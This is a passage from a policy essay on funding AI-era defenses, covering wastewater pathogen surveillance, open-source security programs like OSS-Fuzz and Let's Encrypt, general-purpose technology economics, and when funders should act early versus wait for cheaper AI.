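The president's 2026 budget proposed a new "Biothreat Radar Detection System", which Grimm wants to build around sequencing. But the administration also proposed cutting the CDC's wastewater program from $125 million a year to $25 million, according to Resistbot's petition against the cut, *Fully Fund CDC Wastewater Surveillance Program*. If those figures are right, the proposed cut was larger than the full cost of Grimm's plan for the CDC. The program continued in some form. In October, CDC's *National Wastewater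 Data for Respiratory Viruses* (2026) was still reporting influenza A, COVID-19 and RSV, a common cause of lung infections.

Britain relies more on hospitals. The London hospital group in the table leads a program that sequences samples from patients with respiratory infections, and the UK government is working with the sequencing company Oxford Nanopore to expand it. A national security fund pays for a separate wastewater project at the UK Health Security Agency, according to Healthcare Management's *Wastewater monitoring techniques could catch pandemic threats early*. Wastewater testing and hospital sequencing could complement each other. *A multi-scale model to evaluate airport wastewater surveillance and ICU genomic monitoring* finds that testing aircraft wastewater at airports in England and Wales could lead to earlier first detection of a new respiratory pathogen. Elsewhere in Europe,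 the obstacles to sequencing wastewater include a shortage of skilled staff and the variability of samples, according to Psomopoulos et al. (2026).

None of these payers sells a product to the people it protects. A company can sell a hospital an influenza test, but charging a whole city for early warning is much harder because early warning is a public good.

### What else is missing

To notice something unusual in sewage, an analyst has to know what is normal for that place and season. Even repeated tests can disagree. *Wastewater Metavirome Diversity* found inconsistencies between repeated samples and between the programs used to analyze them. An AI model that detects anomalies would need months of ordinary data from the same sites, which has to be collected in advance. CASPER publishes its sequencing reads, which had grown to about two thirds of all the untargeted wastewater data in the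 main public archive. Such a collection can be used to train models, as wastewater data was for METAGENE-1.

Reference data can also prevent false alarms. In November 2025, CASPER found mumps downstream of an international airport. The virus didn't match the strains in circulation or the vaccine used in the United States, but it exactly matched a vaccine strain used in other countries, so it probably came from a recently vaccinated traveler. Without that strain in a database, the same reads might have looked like a worrying new variant.

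Biodefense also needs clinical records. Grimm and colleagues could not estimate *b* for some common respiratory viruses because too little was known about how many people had them. SecureBio is uncertain about measles for a similar reason. To work out how many cases the network missed, SecureBio would need to know which monitored areas had measles patients on which days. Hospitals and health departments hold much of this information, but privacy rules and incompatible record systems make it hard to combine. A general model could help convert the records into one format once it had permission to read them.

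Measurements of what particular mutations do are scarcer still, and some of these measurements are dangerous. A table showing which mutations help a virus escape immunity would help scientists improve vaccines, but people could also use it to train a model to design a more dangerous virus. Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to keep the riskiest measurements out of public databases and share them only with vetted scientists. Evo 2's developers instead excluded all viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes from its training data.

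Restricting a small amount of data seems reasonable if the rules are narrow and approval is quick. The AI companies' programs for cyber defenders suggest that neither condition will be met automatically. If approval is slow, a laboratory in a poor country could wait months for data about a virus that is spreading there. Most surveillance data shouldn't need such limits, because genetic sequences from a city's sewage show which viruses are circulating but reveal little about how to make one more harmful. The complete genome of a newly discovered pathogen is a harder case, because publishing it quickly helps everyone who makes tests and vaccines, but someone could also use it to build the pathogen.

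### After the alarm

An alert prevents infections only if somebody acts on it. Responders usually first need a cheap test for the new virus, since metagenomic sequencing is too expensive to use on millions of people. SecureBio considers PCR the best method for scaling up detection of one specific target and is looking for ways to shorten the time between finding a new threat and deploying a validated test. A general model can suggest PCR targets from a genome within minutes, but a laboratory then has to check the test on real samples, and factories have to make it.

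Analysis may account for little of the time it takes to develop a vaccine. Moderna and its government partners chose the genetic sequence for their COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorized the vaccine that December. Clinical trials and manufacturing took up nearly all of those 11 months, so a model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved at most two days. Better predictions could still help developers prepare vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance or avoid candidates that would fail in trials.

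Protective equipment works before anyone has identified the pathogen. If 10 million essential workers each needed a $30 reusable respirator (both figures are invented), the stockpile would cost $300 million, however good AI became. A government could buy the respirators this year, whereas during an outbreak it would be competing with other governments for them.

Response capacity also depends on staff, and the United States has been losing them. CIDRAP's *95% of CDC workers say Americans will die because of federal cuts* reports a survey in which 99% of staff said that cuts and a lack of leadership had left the agency unprepared for a pandemic or other emergency. Employees have a stake in that answer, but outside observers have similar worries. Shaw (2025), in *U.S. Biodefense on the Brink*, argues that downsizing and political interference are weakening emergency response. Trust for America's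 Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026) makes a similar argument.

### Could AI make the rest cheap?

Someone who holds the byproduct view can accept all of this and still argue that AI will lower the cost of every step, including the physical ones. Some good evidence supports this. SecureBio's software flags a small fraction of reads for experts to check, and as the number of reads grew, the experts risked getting more flags than they could handle. The team gave frontier models the flagged reads, a search tool and clear instructions, which cut the human workload by about 80% without anyone having to train a special model.

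AI could also choose better samples, which might matter more than cheaper sequencing. If passengers from one region are ten times as likely to be infected as passengers in general, sampling their flights raises *p* tenfold and cuts the reads needed to a tenth. A model that followed outbreak reports and flight schedules could redirect samplers every day.

The largest saving may be in *b*. If part of the 600-fold difference between the California and Ohio studies comes from laboratory methods, using the best method everywhere could save more than years of falling sequencing prices would. General models could help plan the experiments needed to find that method. Tests may also get cheaper. British researchers are trialling a 60-second test for winter respiratory viruses that costs £2 to £3, according to Pathology in Practice, though the trial has yet to establish how accurate the test is.

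These savings would make each dollar of biodefense funding buy more, but someone would still have to provide the money. SecureBio, for example, had already automated much of its review with general models and built a laboratory that could process more than 80 samples a week. Before the OpenAI Foundation's grant, it was running well below that capacity because it couldn't afford enough flow cells, the disposable parts that hold the genetic material inside a sequencing machine.

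## Why general-purpose technologies need complementary investment

SecureBio's underused laboratory is a small example of a pattern economists have long studied in factories and offices. A new technology makes one part of a job much cheaper, but the whole job hardly improves until somebody pays for the skills, data, equipment and reorganization around it. Economists call this spending complementary investment. The history of electricity and computers shows how much of it a technology can need, but is less useful for deciding who should pay, because factory owners mostly paid for the changes to their own factories.

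### Why both sides invest too little

The usual definition of a general-purpose technology comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which appeared in a journal in 1995. Such a technology has uses in many industries, keeps improving for a long time, and depends on further inventions by the industries that use it. One of their examples is the electric motor, which cut energy costs but also let engineers design better factories. General AI models fit the definition too. In security, the users' inventions include harnesses and test systems. (Economists shorten "general-purpose technology" to GPT, which has nothing to do with the name of OpenAI's models.)

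Makers of a general-purpose technology and the companies that apply it make each other's inventions more valuable, but whoever pays for an invention keeps only part of the benefit. In a hypothetical example, an AI company could spend $6 million making its model better at reading the code in medical devices, and a device maker could spend $6 million on a system for testing the model's patches. The two companies would share any benefit equally.

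| Who invests | Total benefit | AI company's gain after costs | Device maker's gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI company only | $10 million | –$1 million | $5 million |
| Device maker only | $10 million | $5 million | –$1 million |
| Both | $24 million | $6 million | $6 million |

If one company invests alone, it loses $1 million, even though the two companies together gain $4 million. If each expects the other to wait, neither invests, and they miss the $12 million they would gain together if both invested.

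In 2026 AI companies are plainly already investing. In the example, once the AI company has invested, the device maker's test system adds $14 million of benefit. The device maker spends $6 million on the system and keeps half the benefit, $7 million, so it goes ahead without a grant. This is a good argument for the byproduct view, but only for users who keep enough of the benefit. The device maker has to keep at least 43% of the $14 million to break even. Volunteers who maintain a free library keep almost none of the benefit to its users, so a better model alone won't give them enough reason to build a test system.

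### Factories that bought motors and changed little else

The economic historian Paul David made electric motors the standard example in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer". Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel drove a factory's machines through shafts and belts. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that owners often just added electric motors to this equipment. Each motor turned a shaft that still drove a group of machines, so the building and layout stayed much the same.

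The large gains from electrification came when factories gave individual machines their own motors. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and house them in lighter, single-story buildings that didn't have to support overhead shafts. They could also change one department without stopping the whole plant. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) concludes that the extra output from the same labor and capital mattered more than the energy saved.

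All this took about 40 years. Electric motors supplied less than 0.5% of mechanical power in American factories at the end of the 1880s and about 5% in 1899, according to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000). They reached just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing's total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

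Much of the delay was sensible. Owners would have lost money by scrapping steam-age factories that still worked, and cheap power from regional utilities became widely available only after about 1914. When redesign became profitable, the owners paid for it themselves. Government also played a part, because political changes had let the utilities escape regulation by individual towns and build large networks. The example is therefore much better evidence that complementary investment was necessary than that it needed dedicated funding.

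The surge also had causes other than motors. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and inflation-adjusted hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. The economist Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), gives more credit to America's tolerance for "creative destruction", in which new businesses replace old ones. His reason is that productivity grew in many sectors at once. But over the decade it grew by about 76% in manufacturing and only 14% in farming. Within manufacturing, the industries that electrified more also made better use of their capital. Electrification probably caused a large share of the surge, though nobody can say exactly how much.

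Britain and the United States got very different results from electrification. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. As a latecomer, it could copy methods that Americans had worked out slowly. Yet British manufacturing productivity grew only 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937. David and Wright suggest that schooling was part of the reason. American employers could hire high school graduates who learned new routines easily, while Britain's apprenticeships were declining and nothing had replaced them. Britain also had other economic troubles, including an overvalued pound.

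### The computer puzzle

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David answered that it was too early to look for the productivity gains. Computers provided 4.9% of the services that American businesses got from their durable equipment in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990, so the country was about as far along in adopting computers as its factories had been in adopting electricity around 1900.

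Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, find that productivity growth tended to be lower in the eras of electrification and computing than at other times. But Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, compares computing with steam and electricity and finds that computing's contribution to growth was already relatively large before 1995, which suggests that people had expected too much of computers.

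Studies of individual companies give more direct evidence that companies need to reorganize. In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied a few hundred large American companies. Companies gained more from computers when they also gave workers more say over their work and employed more skilled people. Well-run companies may have been better at all of these things, so the study can't prove that reorganization caused the gains.

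David's account of the personal computer shows that general-purpose technology can displace the specialized tools a funder pays for. In the 1970s, companies sold machines built only for word processing. Personal computers displaced them in the mid-1980s because they were more flexible and easier to upgrade. If a charity had paid to develop a better dedicated word processor in 1980, its product would have been displaced within a few years. But specialized work was still needed. Businesses had to adapt personal computers to each task, which was costly, and many used them without changing how they organized work. David was optimistic about what computers would eventually do for productivity, but still thought it "foolish to adopt a passive public policy stance and simply await its arrival."

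### The productivity J-curve

Part of the puzzle may come from how statisticians measure productivity. If a company spends a year training staff and redesigning its work around new software, its accounts record the wages as a cost but don't count the improved organization as output. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models the effect on measured productivity, which dips and then rises like the letter J. At first, measured productivity is too low because statisticians don't count the improvements people are producing. Later, those improvements help produce goods and services that statisticians do count, so measured productivity grows too fast.

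In simplified form, the correction is:

true growth ≈ measured growth + (i × growth of hidden investment) − (c × growth of hidden capital)

Hidden investment is each year's uncounted spending on reorganization, training and similar improvements. Hidden capital is the stock built up from it. The weight *i* is the value of hidden investment as a share of measured output, and *c* is the income hidden capital earns, also as a share of measured output. The table applies the formula to invented figures.

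| | Early years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden investment (*i*) | 2% of output, growing 50% a year | 4% of output, not growing |
| Income from hidden capital (*c*) | 0.5% of output | 5% of output |
| Growth of hidden capital | 50% a year | 8% a year |
| Measured productivity growth | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| True productivity growth | 1.75% | 1.6% |

Measured growth doubles in this example, although true growth falls slightly.

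After adjusting for unrecorded investment related to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures indicated. This estimate depends on inferring the size of that investment from companies' stock market values, which can also rise for other reasons.

Software defense could have its own J-curve. A project that spends a month writing a threat model and better tests will fix fewer flaws that month, but it may fix more for years afterwards. Some of the low patch rate for the flaws Anthropic has reported could reflect this kind of preparation, but it could equally reflect volunteers falling further behind. Both look the same in the early figures, so a funder would have to ask projects how they were spending their time. The J-curve also doesn't show who should pay, since companies made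 most of the hidden investments in computing for their own benefit.

### OSS-Fuzz

Defensive technology has closer precedents than factory motors. Fuzzing was already an established method when Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016, but each project had to set up its own tests and find the computing power to run them. Google supplied the machines and staff for free. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that after five months the service covered 47 projects, ran 10 trillion tests a day, and had found more than 1,000 bugs, including 264 potential vulnerabilities.

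*OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects* reports that OSS-Fuzz had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025. The number of projects had grown roughly 20-fold in eight years. Fuzzing software was also improving over that time, and some of the projects would probably have adopted fuzzing anyway. Nobody kept a comparison group of similar projects that stayed out, so it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to OSS-Fuzz. But few volunteers could have paid for testing on this scale, and a company that uses one library has little reason to test a thousand of them.

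The free computing that OSS-Fuzz provided wasn't enough. Maintainers also had to write and maintain fuzz targets, the small programs that feed test inputs to a particular piece of code, and then fix the bugs the tests found. By November 2024, an AI model had written some of these targets, and they had helped OSS-Fuzz find 26 more vulnerabilities, including one that had been in OpenSSL for two decades (Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*). Google could use the model this way because it had already spent eight years building a system to run the tests and report the results.

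General models haven't made OSS-Fuzz obsolete either. Kilian and Ingram argue that most projects can't afford to have a frontier model scan a large codebase continuously, while OSS-Fuzz costs them nothing and almost never raises a false alarm. Both work at Google, which runs OSS-Fuzz, but they are right about the difference in price.

### Let's Encrypt

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website so nobody in between can read or change it. A site needs a certificate, a digital document that lets browsers verify they have reached the right site. In 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019, *Let's Encrypt*). Administrators often needed more than an hour to install one, and they had to repeat the work when it expired.

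Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015. It issues free certificates that software can request, install and renew automatically. A nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), runs it on donations. The first sponsors were Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust, according to ISRG's *10 years* (2025). In May 2019 ISRG had only 13 full-time staff, though Let's Encrypt had already issued certificates for more than 200 million domain names.

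The EFF reports that 27% of page loads used HTTPS in 2013. According to *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025), the share was 39% when Let's Encrypt started and about 80% some five years later. It has stayed near 80% worldwide since then. Aas writes that Let's Encrypt "can't claim all the credit" for the increase.

That modesty is justified. The share had already risen 12 percentage points in roughly the two and a half years before the launch. At the same pace it would have reached about 63% by late 2020, so the old trend alone could account for more than half the increase. Browsers also began warning people about sites without encryption, which gave site owners another reason to switch. In September 2019, Let's Encrypt's certificates protected only 3.7% of the secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version. The busiest sites, which account for much of people's browsing,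 mostly used other suppliers.

The effect on small websites is much easier to believe. In early 2019, Let's Encrypt supplied the certificates for 35% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular, but only 5% of those in the top thousand. Most sites that adopted it were new to HTTPS, but of the adopters that had stayed in the top million since 2015, 75% had already had a certificate from another provider.

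There was little sign that the market alone would make certificates cheap. The five largest sellers charged at least as much in 2019 as in 2015, even with a free competitor. Another company had offered free certificates for noncommercial use since 2011, but it charged for canceling them. Let's Encrypt succeeded because it was free and automatic. About 200 hosting companies built it into their services, and many turned on encryption for customers who had never asked for it. This is probably the best example of defensive technology reaching neglected systems, and a small amount of dedicated funding made it possible.

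Patches will be harder to spread this way because a patch has to work with whatever else is running on a particular machine. Every site needs much the same kind of certificate, and a computer can check who controls a web address within seconds. Even so, installing certificates caused some of the same difficulties. Certbot, a program the EFF created to install them, edits a server's settings, runs tests and undoes its changes if a test fails. Editing the settings was among the hardest parts of the project because the settings files of popular web servers follow poorly documented rules.

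### How fast AI is spreading

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect a long delay between a capable model and a useful defense, though the delay may be short if organizations adopt AI quickly enough. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Researchers can improve a model in months, but companies still have to turn it into dependable products, and people have to change their habits, rules and organizations to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous. That includes much of what defenders most want to protect, such as hospital equipment and the control computers in water plants.

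*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), a survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, is the best-known evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. It found that about 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers had reached only about 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this comparison counts occasional users. By the survey's own estimate, people used generative AI in only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours. Price also matters, since anybody with a phone could try a chatbot for free, while an early personal computer cost thousands of dollars.

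Those surveys describe much weaker models than today's. Evidence from software security in 2026 shows that some steps move much faster than others. Companies with general models found and patched thousands of flaws in their own software within weeks, far faster than factories electrified. But when the PHP emergency began in October, servers known to be running versions that no longer received fixes far outnumbered those known to be fully updated. Narayanan and Kapoor's account therefore fits the installation of patches well, but it fits the search for flaws poorly.

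The stronger objection to the electricity comparison is that an AI agent can do some of the redesign itself, which a motor could not. It can write a harness, draft a threat model or adapt old code to a new version of PHP. At SecureBio, general models already do most of the reviewing of suspicious reads. No factory owner in 1900 could get a comparable gain from a motor and a page of instructions. For work that consists mainly of reading, writing and testing code, a forecast of 40 years is almost certainly too long.

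But agents remove only the part of complementary investment that consists of work they can do. Hospitals and water plants still have to wait for approvals and planned maintenance, and somebody has to take responsibility if an agent breaks an important system. These delays may last a long time even if the agent's work costs almost nothing.

### What the comparison can prove

A historical analogy can identify a mechanism and suggest where to look for it, but it can't predict when the effect will arrive. David and Wright acknowledge this limit in their own comparison of computers with electricity. The slow spread of electricity was a good reason not to give up on computers in the 1990s, but it did not prove that a surge in productivity must follow or show when to expect one. They also worry that economists apply the "general-purpose" label to too many inventions, from the waterwheel to the laser.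 Calling AI a general-purpose technology therefore doesn't establish that defense needs another $100 million.

OSS-Fuzz and Let's Encrypt are closer comparisons, but people remember them because they worked. The 2022 pledges to secure open-source software are also a precedent, and they did not end the shortage of maintainers. A fair test would compare all such programs, including those that achieved little.

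A factory owner who waited ten years to install electric motors lost some profit, but a hospital that waits to use AI for defense becomes less safe as attackers improve. Attackers also need much less complementary investment, since they can try an exploit without a maintainer's approval and don't have to keep the target running. Defenders could therefore adopt AI much faster than factories adopted electricity and still fall behind.

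## Whether funding defense early is worth it if capability gets cheaper

Delay is more dangerous for a hospital than it was for a factory owner, but a funder may still do better to wait. A charity that pays for a security tool today may find next year that a general model does the same job with a short prompt, much as Claude Code outdid purpose-built patching tools. Prices are also falling. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of 13-fold a year, a scan that costs $20 million today would cost about $1.5 million next year. In the meantime, the charity could spend the money on respirators or wastewater samples.

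Waiting was probably the better choice for formal verification, the mathematical proofs of security that IFP thought better models might make affordable. Inabinet reports in *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (2026) that by May 2026 Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was arguing that AI-assisted verification would become one of the most important tools in cybersecurity. A funder who paid engineers to write the proofs by hand in 2025 would have got far fewer for the money than one who waited.

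But lower prices also help attackers, and the security firm zkSecurity argues that most attackers adapt faster than most defenders. A short delay in making a fix can also cause a long delay in installing it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that software in critical infrastructure sometimes goes unpatched for years or decades. If a water plant installs updates once a year, a fix that arrives a month late may miss that year's update and leave the flaw open for another year.

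### A rule for deciding

A funder can compare these costs with a simple rule. Fund now if:

(monthly harm avoided × months gained) + lasting benefit > extra cost of acting early

"Months gained" is how much sooner the protection arrives because of the grant. "Lasting benefit" is whatever stays useful after the cheaper option appears. "Extra cost" is what the funder would save by waiting, which is the whole grant if somebody else would later do the work for free.

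The earlier estimate for 1,000 open-source projects was $20 million for computing and $15.6 million for the labor of fixing about 3,900 serious flaws. Waiting a year saves $18.5 million, all of it in computing, but leaves the flaws open for 12 months. The assumptions here are that acting now would prevent half of the attacks on these flaws, that each exploited flaw causes one incident, and that acting now has no lasting benefit. Each incident costs $4.8 million, the average that IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) assumes.

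The table shows how the answer changes with the likelihood of attack and labor's share of the cost, keeping the total at $35.6 million.

| Chance that attackers exploit a given flaw that year | Harm avoided by acting now | Labor 10% of cost (waiting saves $29.6 million) | Labor 44% of cost (waiting saves $18.5 million) | Labor 90% of cost (waiting saves $3.3 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $4.7 million | Wait | Wait | Fund now |
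| 0.2% | $18.7 million | Wait | Nearly even | Fund now |
| 0.5% | $46.8 million | Fund now | Fund now | Fund now |

IFP assumes that attackers exploit about 0.5% of vulnerabilities but doesn't give a time period, so the yearly figure could be lower. However, one flaw can harm thousands of organizations, as the PHP emergency threatened to do, so counting one incident per flaw may greatly understate the harm.

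The example also assumes that labor gets no cheaper. If AI cut the labor cost by three quarters within the year, waiting would save about $30 million, and the break-even chance of attack in the 44% column would rise from 0.2% to about 0.3%.

Whether to fund the scan now also depends on what others would do. Suppose an AI company would donate the same scan in three months, and the charity would pay for the repairs either way. Even at a 0.5% chance of attack, spending $20 million on the scan now would avoid only about $11.7 million of harm, so the charity should wait.

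Delaying repairs, unlike delaying scans, would save a funder only whatever AI takes off the labor cost, because Anthropic has already paid for the computing used to find thousands of reported flaws that have no known patch. The argument for delaying scans also weakens with time. Waiting one year would save $18.5 million, but waiting a second would save only another $1.4 million.

### Speeding up defense on purpose

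Differential technology development means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wanted more research on vaccines, protective gear and sensors, and wanted to delay biological weapons as much as possible. In the same paper, he favored getting superintelligence early because it could reduce other dangers, so following the principle doesn't always mean choosing narrow defensive projects over general progress.

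In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg starts from the conjecture that people will eventually develop every important capability that is possible. Even if they do, the order matters. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and having them first could have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. A defense can therefore be worth funding early even if somebody would eventually build it anyway.

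Sandberg puts more hope in speeding up defenses than in bans. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority can enforce the rules. An open-weight model that anyone can download meets none of these conditions.

Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, add that the strategy works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, which they think is sometimes possible. The effects of tools that detect software vulnerabilities are hard to foresee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites these tools as an example of how developing AI for defense may also speed up offense. This is a stronger objection to funding them than to funding repairs or wastewater sampling, which help attackers much less.

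Another objection is that faster progress in general may already favor defense. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a world in which large organizations have the newest technology and small, possibly dangerous groups are *T* years behind. If technology grows at a yearly rate *g*, and *s* and *o* measure how readily science produces safe and offensive capabilities, then:

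safe capabilities ÷ offensive capabilities = (s ÷ o) × (1 + g)^T

With *s* equal to *o* and a lag of ten years, the ratio is 1.34 when technology grows 3% a year and 1.63 when it grows 5%. Defenders gain even though nobody has chosen defensive projects. But the advantage shrinks if AI gives small groups some of the newest capabilities immediately, and disappears if it gives them all. An open-weight model nearly matched Mythos Preview at browser exploits within about five months, so the lag in that skill is already short. The calculation is also based on what defenders could use, but many of the failures in 2026 happened because nobody had installed the available fixes.

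In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin proposed "d/acc", which mainly means accelerating technologies that are defensive and decentralized. He grants that each generation of technology often fixes the problems of the last, but argues that this takes deliberate effort. For example, the ozone layer is recovering because of international agreements, and solar panels improved so much because governments and companies funded the research. These examples support funding defense, though people had decades to work on both problems, and a fast-moving pandemic would allow much less time.

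Buterin's later essay *d/acc* (2025) explains that the market won't pay for all of this because defenses that no single company controls are harder to sell. Some important projects therefore need outside funding. Buterin admits that this funding can turn into a popularity contest, where visible applications get the money and obscure components that other software depends on get none.

The objection Buterin found most compelling is that very powerful AI might arrive within a few years, before anyone can build enough defenses. Buterin proposes making people legally liable for harm and, if that isn't enough, being able to cut the world's AI computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. In proposing this, Buterin concedes that faster defense might not be enough by itself. One version of the proposal would make owners liable if an AI hacked their equipment and used it to cause a catastrophe. This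 could get owners to patch neglected systems, which a grant for scanning can't do. Buterin mostly treats better AI as a way to build defenses faster, which gives a funder little help in deciding which projects to postpone because general progress might overtake them.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defenses, because they would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, but it accepts that they might still avert some risks. A funder who wants to protect hospitals from ransomware can succeed without defending against all of those weapons.

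Forethought's work on AI tools deals most directly with projects that general progress would overtake. Forethought expects the most obviously profitable applications to arrive so quickly that funding may speed them up by only weeks or months, but thinks it could speed up less profitable ones by many months or even years. These are judgments from March 2025 rather than measurements, but they fit what happened next, when companies quickly paid to scan and patch their own code while volunteers' projects fell behind.

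Forethought would still fund a harness that the next model will make obsolete, if the harness helps during a critical period or produces data that later models can use. If somebody will soon be able to do the work cheaply, Forethought suggests waiting and concentrating on something else. In its appendices, it favors datasets over harnesses built for particular models. It also favors work that AI will automate slowly, such as biological experiments.

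*The Great Refactor*, by Bradley and Sastry, proposes translating 100 million lines of code into Rust, at a cost of about $100 million over five years. IFP published it in *The Launch Sequence*, a collection arguing that commercial incentives may not deliver AI's benefits quickly enough. The plan assumes that general models will keep getting better at translation, so it advises against spending heavily on complex software to help them. About 70% of the budget would pay for expert staff, whose work would include choosing libraries, checking the new code and helping maintainers adopt it.

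IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. Assuming those savings came evenly over ten years, each year of delay would cost $200 million. Waiting could save at most the $30 million that isn't for staff, unless AI also reduced the number of staff needed. Starting early would then be worthwhile unless the real benefit was less than 15% of IFP's estimate.

The savings could be less than $2 billion. IFP assumes that a flaw costs $3,000 to fix and has a 0.5% chance of causing a $4.8 million incident, so preventing one saves about $27,000. Saving $2 billion would therefore require preventing about 74,000 memory-safety flaws. Since IFP assumes these are 70% of all flaws, the old code would need to contain roughly one flaw per thousand lines, which may be too many for well-tested libraries. The savings also depend on people using the new code. IFP warns that organizations may be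 slow to install it, that many maintainers don't know Rust, and that attackers will turn to other kinds of flaws.

### Which investments last

Because the rule depends partly on lasting benefit, a funder needs to know which work would still be useful after a better model arrives. The evidence so far suggests the following.

| Investment | Evidence | Likely useful life |
|---|---|---|
| Biological data | Developers trained METAGENE-1 on wastewater sequences that later models can also use | Many years for measurements; less for data on what is currently normal |
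| Samplers and sequencing laboratories | SecureBio's laboratory remained useful as models improved, but ran below capacity for lack of supplies | Years, if somebody pays the running costs |
| Trusted maintainers | In Tidelift's program, 55% were neutral about continuing the work without pay or unlikely to do so | As long as the pay continues |
| Update channels | Let's Encrypt has issued free certificates automatically since 2015 | A decade or more, with a small staff |
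| Fine-tuned models | General Claude models beat ESM-2, a protein model from 2022, at predicting which virus shells would assemble | Months to a few years |
| Harnesses | A detailed prompt and code map raised a small model's score by 86% but GPT-5.5's by only 2% | Often one generation of models for the instructions; longer for the testing parts |
| Prompts | SecureBio's instructions to general models helped cut its reviewers' work by about 80% | Short, but they cost little to replace |

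Some data stays accurate without upkeep, such as a measurement of what a mutation does to a virus, but a map of open-source components needs constant updating. For that reason, Ronald Lewis of Black Duck told ReversingLabs that such a map would be infrastructure rather than a product. Benchmarks can also become less useful over time, as OpenAI found with its protein-binding test.

The placement of maintainers is the least certain in the table. They currently do work that AI can't take over, because projects trust them to accept or reject changes. If AI patches become reliable enough to accept with little review, paying for more reviewers will matter less. Someone would still have to decide which versions to support and which drawbacks to accept, as the PHP team did.

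Some toolmakers already avoid elaborate harnesses. DARPA began a research program on translating C into Rust in June 2025, with six teams taking very different approaches, according to Wallach (2026). Intel, which built a translation tool for the program, explains in its post *IDEAS for TRACTOR* that it kept the tool as simple as possible instead of betting on a complex system of agents. This is only one company's design choice, but it fits the tests in which simple harnesses did as well as complicated ones. The testing parts can last much longer, as OSS-Fuzz shows by still being in use after a decade.

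A fine-tuned model that is cheaper to run, like Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, may stay useful even after a general model becomes more skilled. But if general models keep getting 13 times cheaper each year, a fine-tuned model that costs a tenth as much to run will lose its price advantage in about 11 months.

An investment that is useful only briefly can still be worth making if it is cheap or the danger is immediate. A $2 million harness that lasts six months and has no value afterward must prevent about $330,000 of harm a month to be worth building. A set of prompts that takes a week to write and costs $5,000 must prevent only about $830 of harm a month over the same period.
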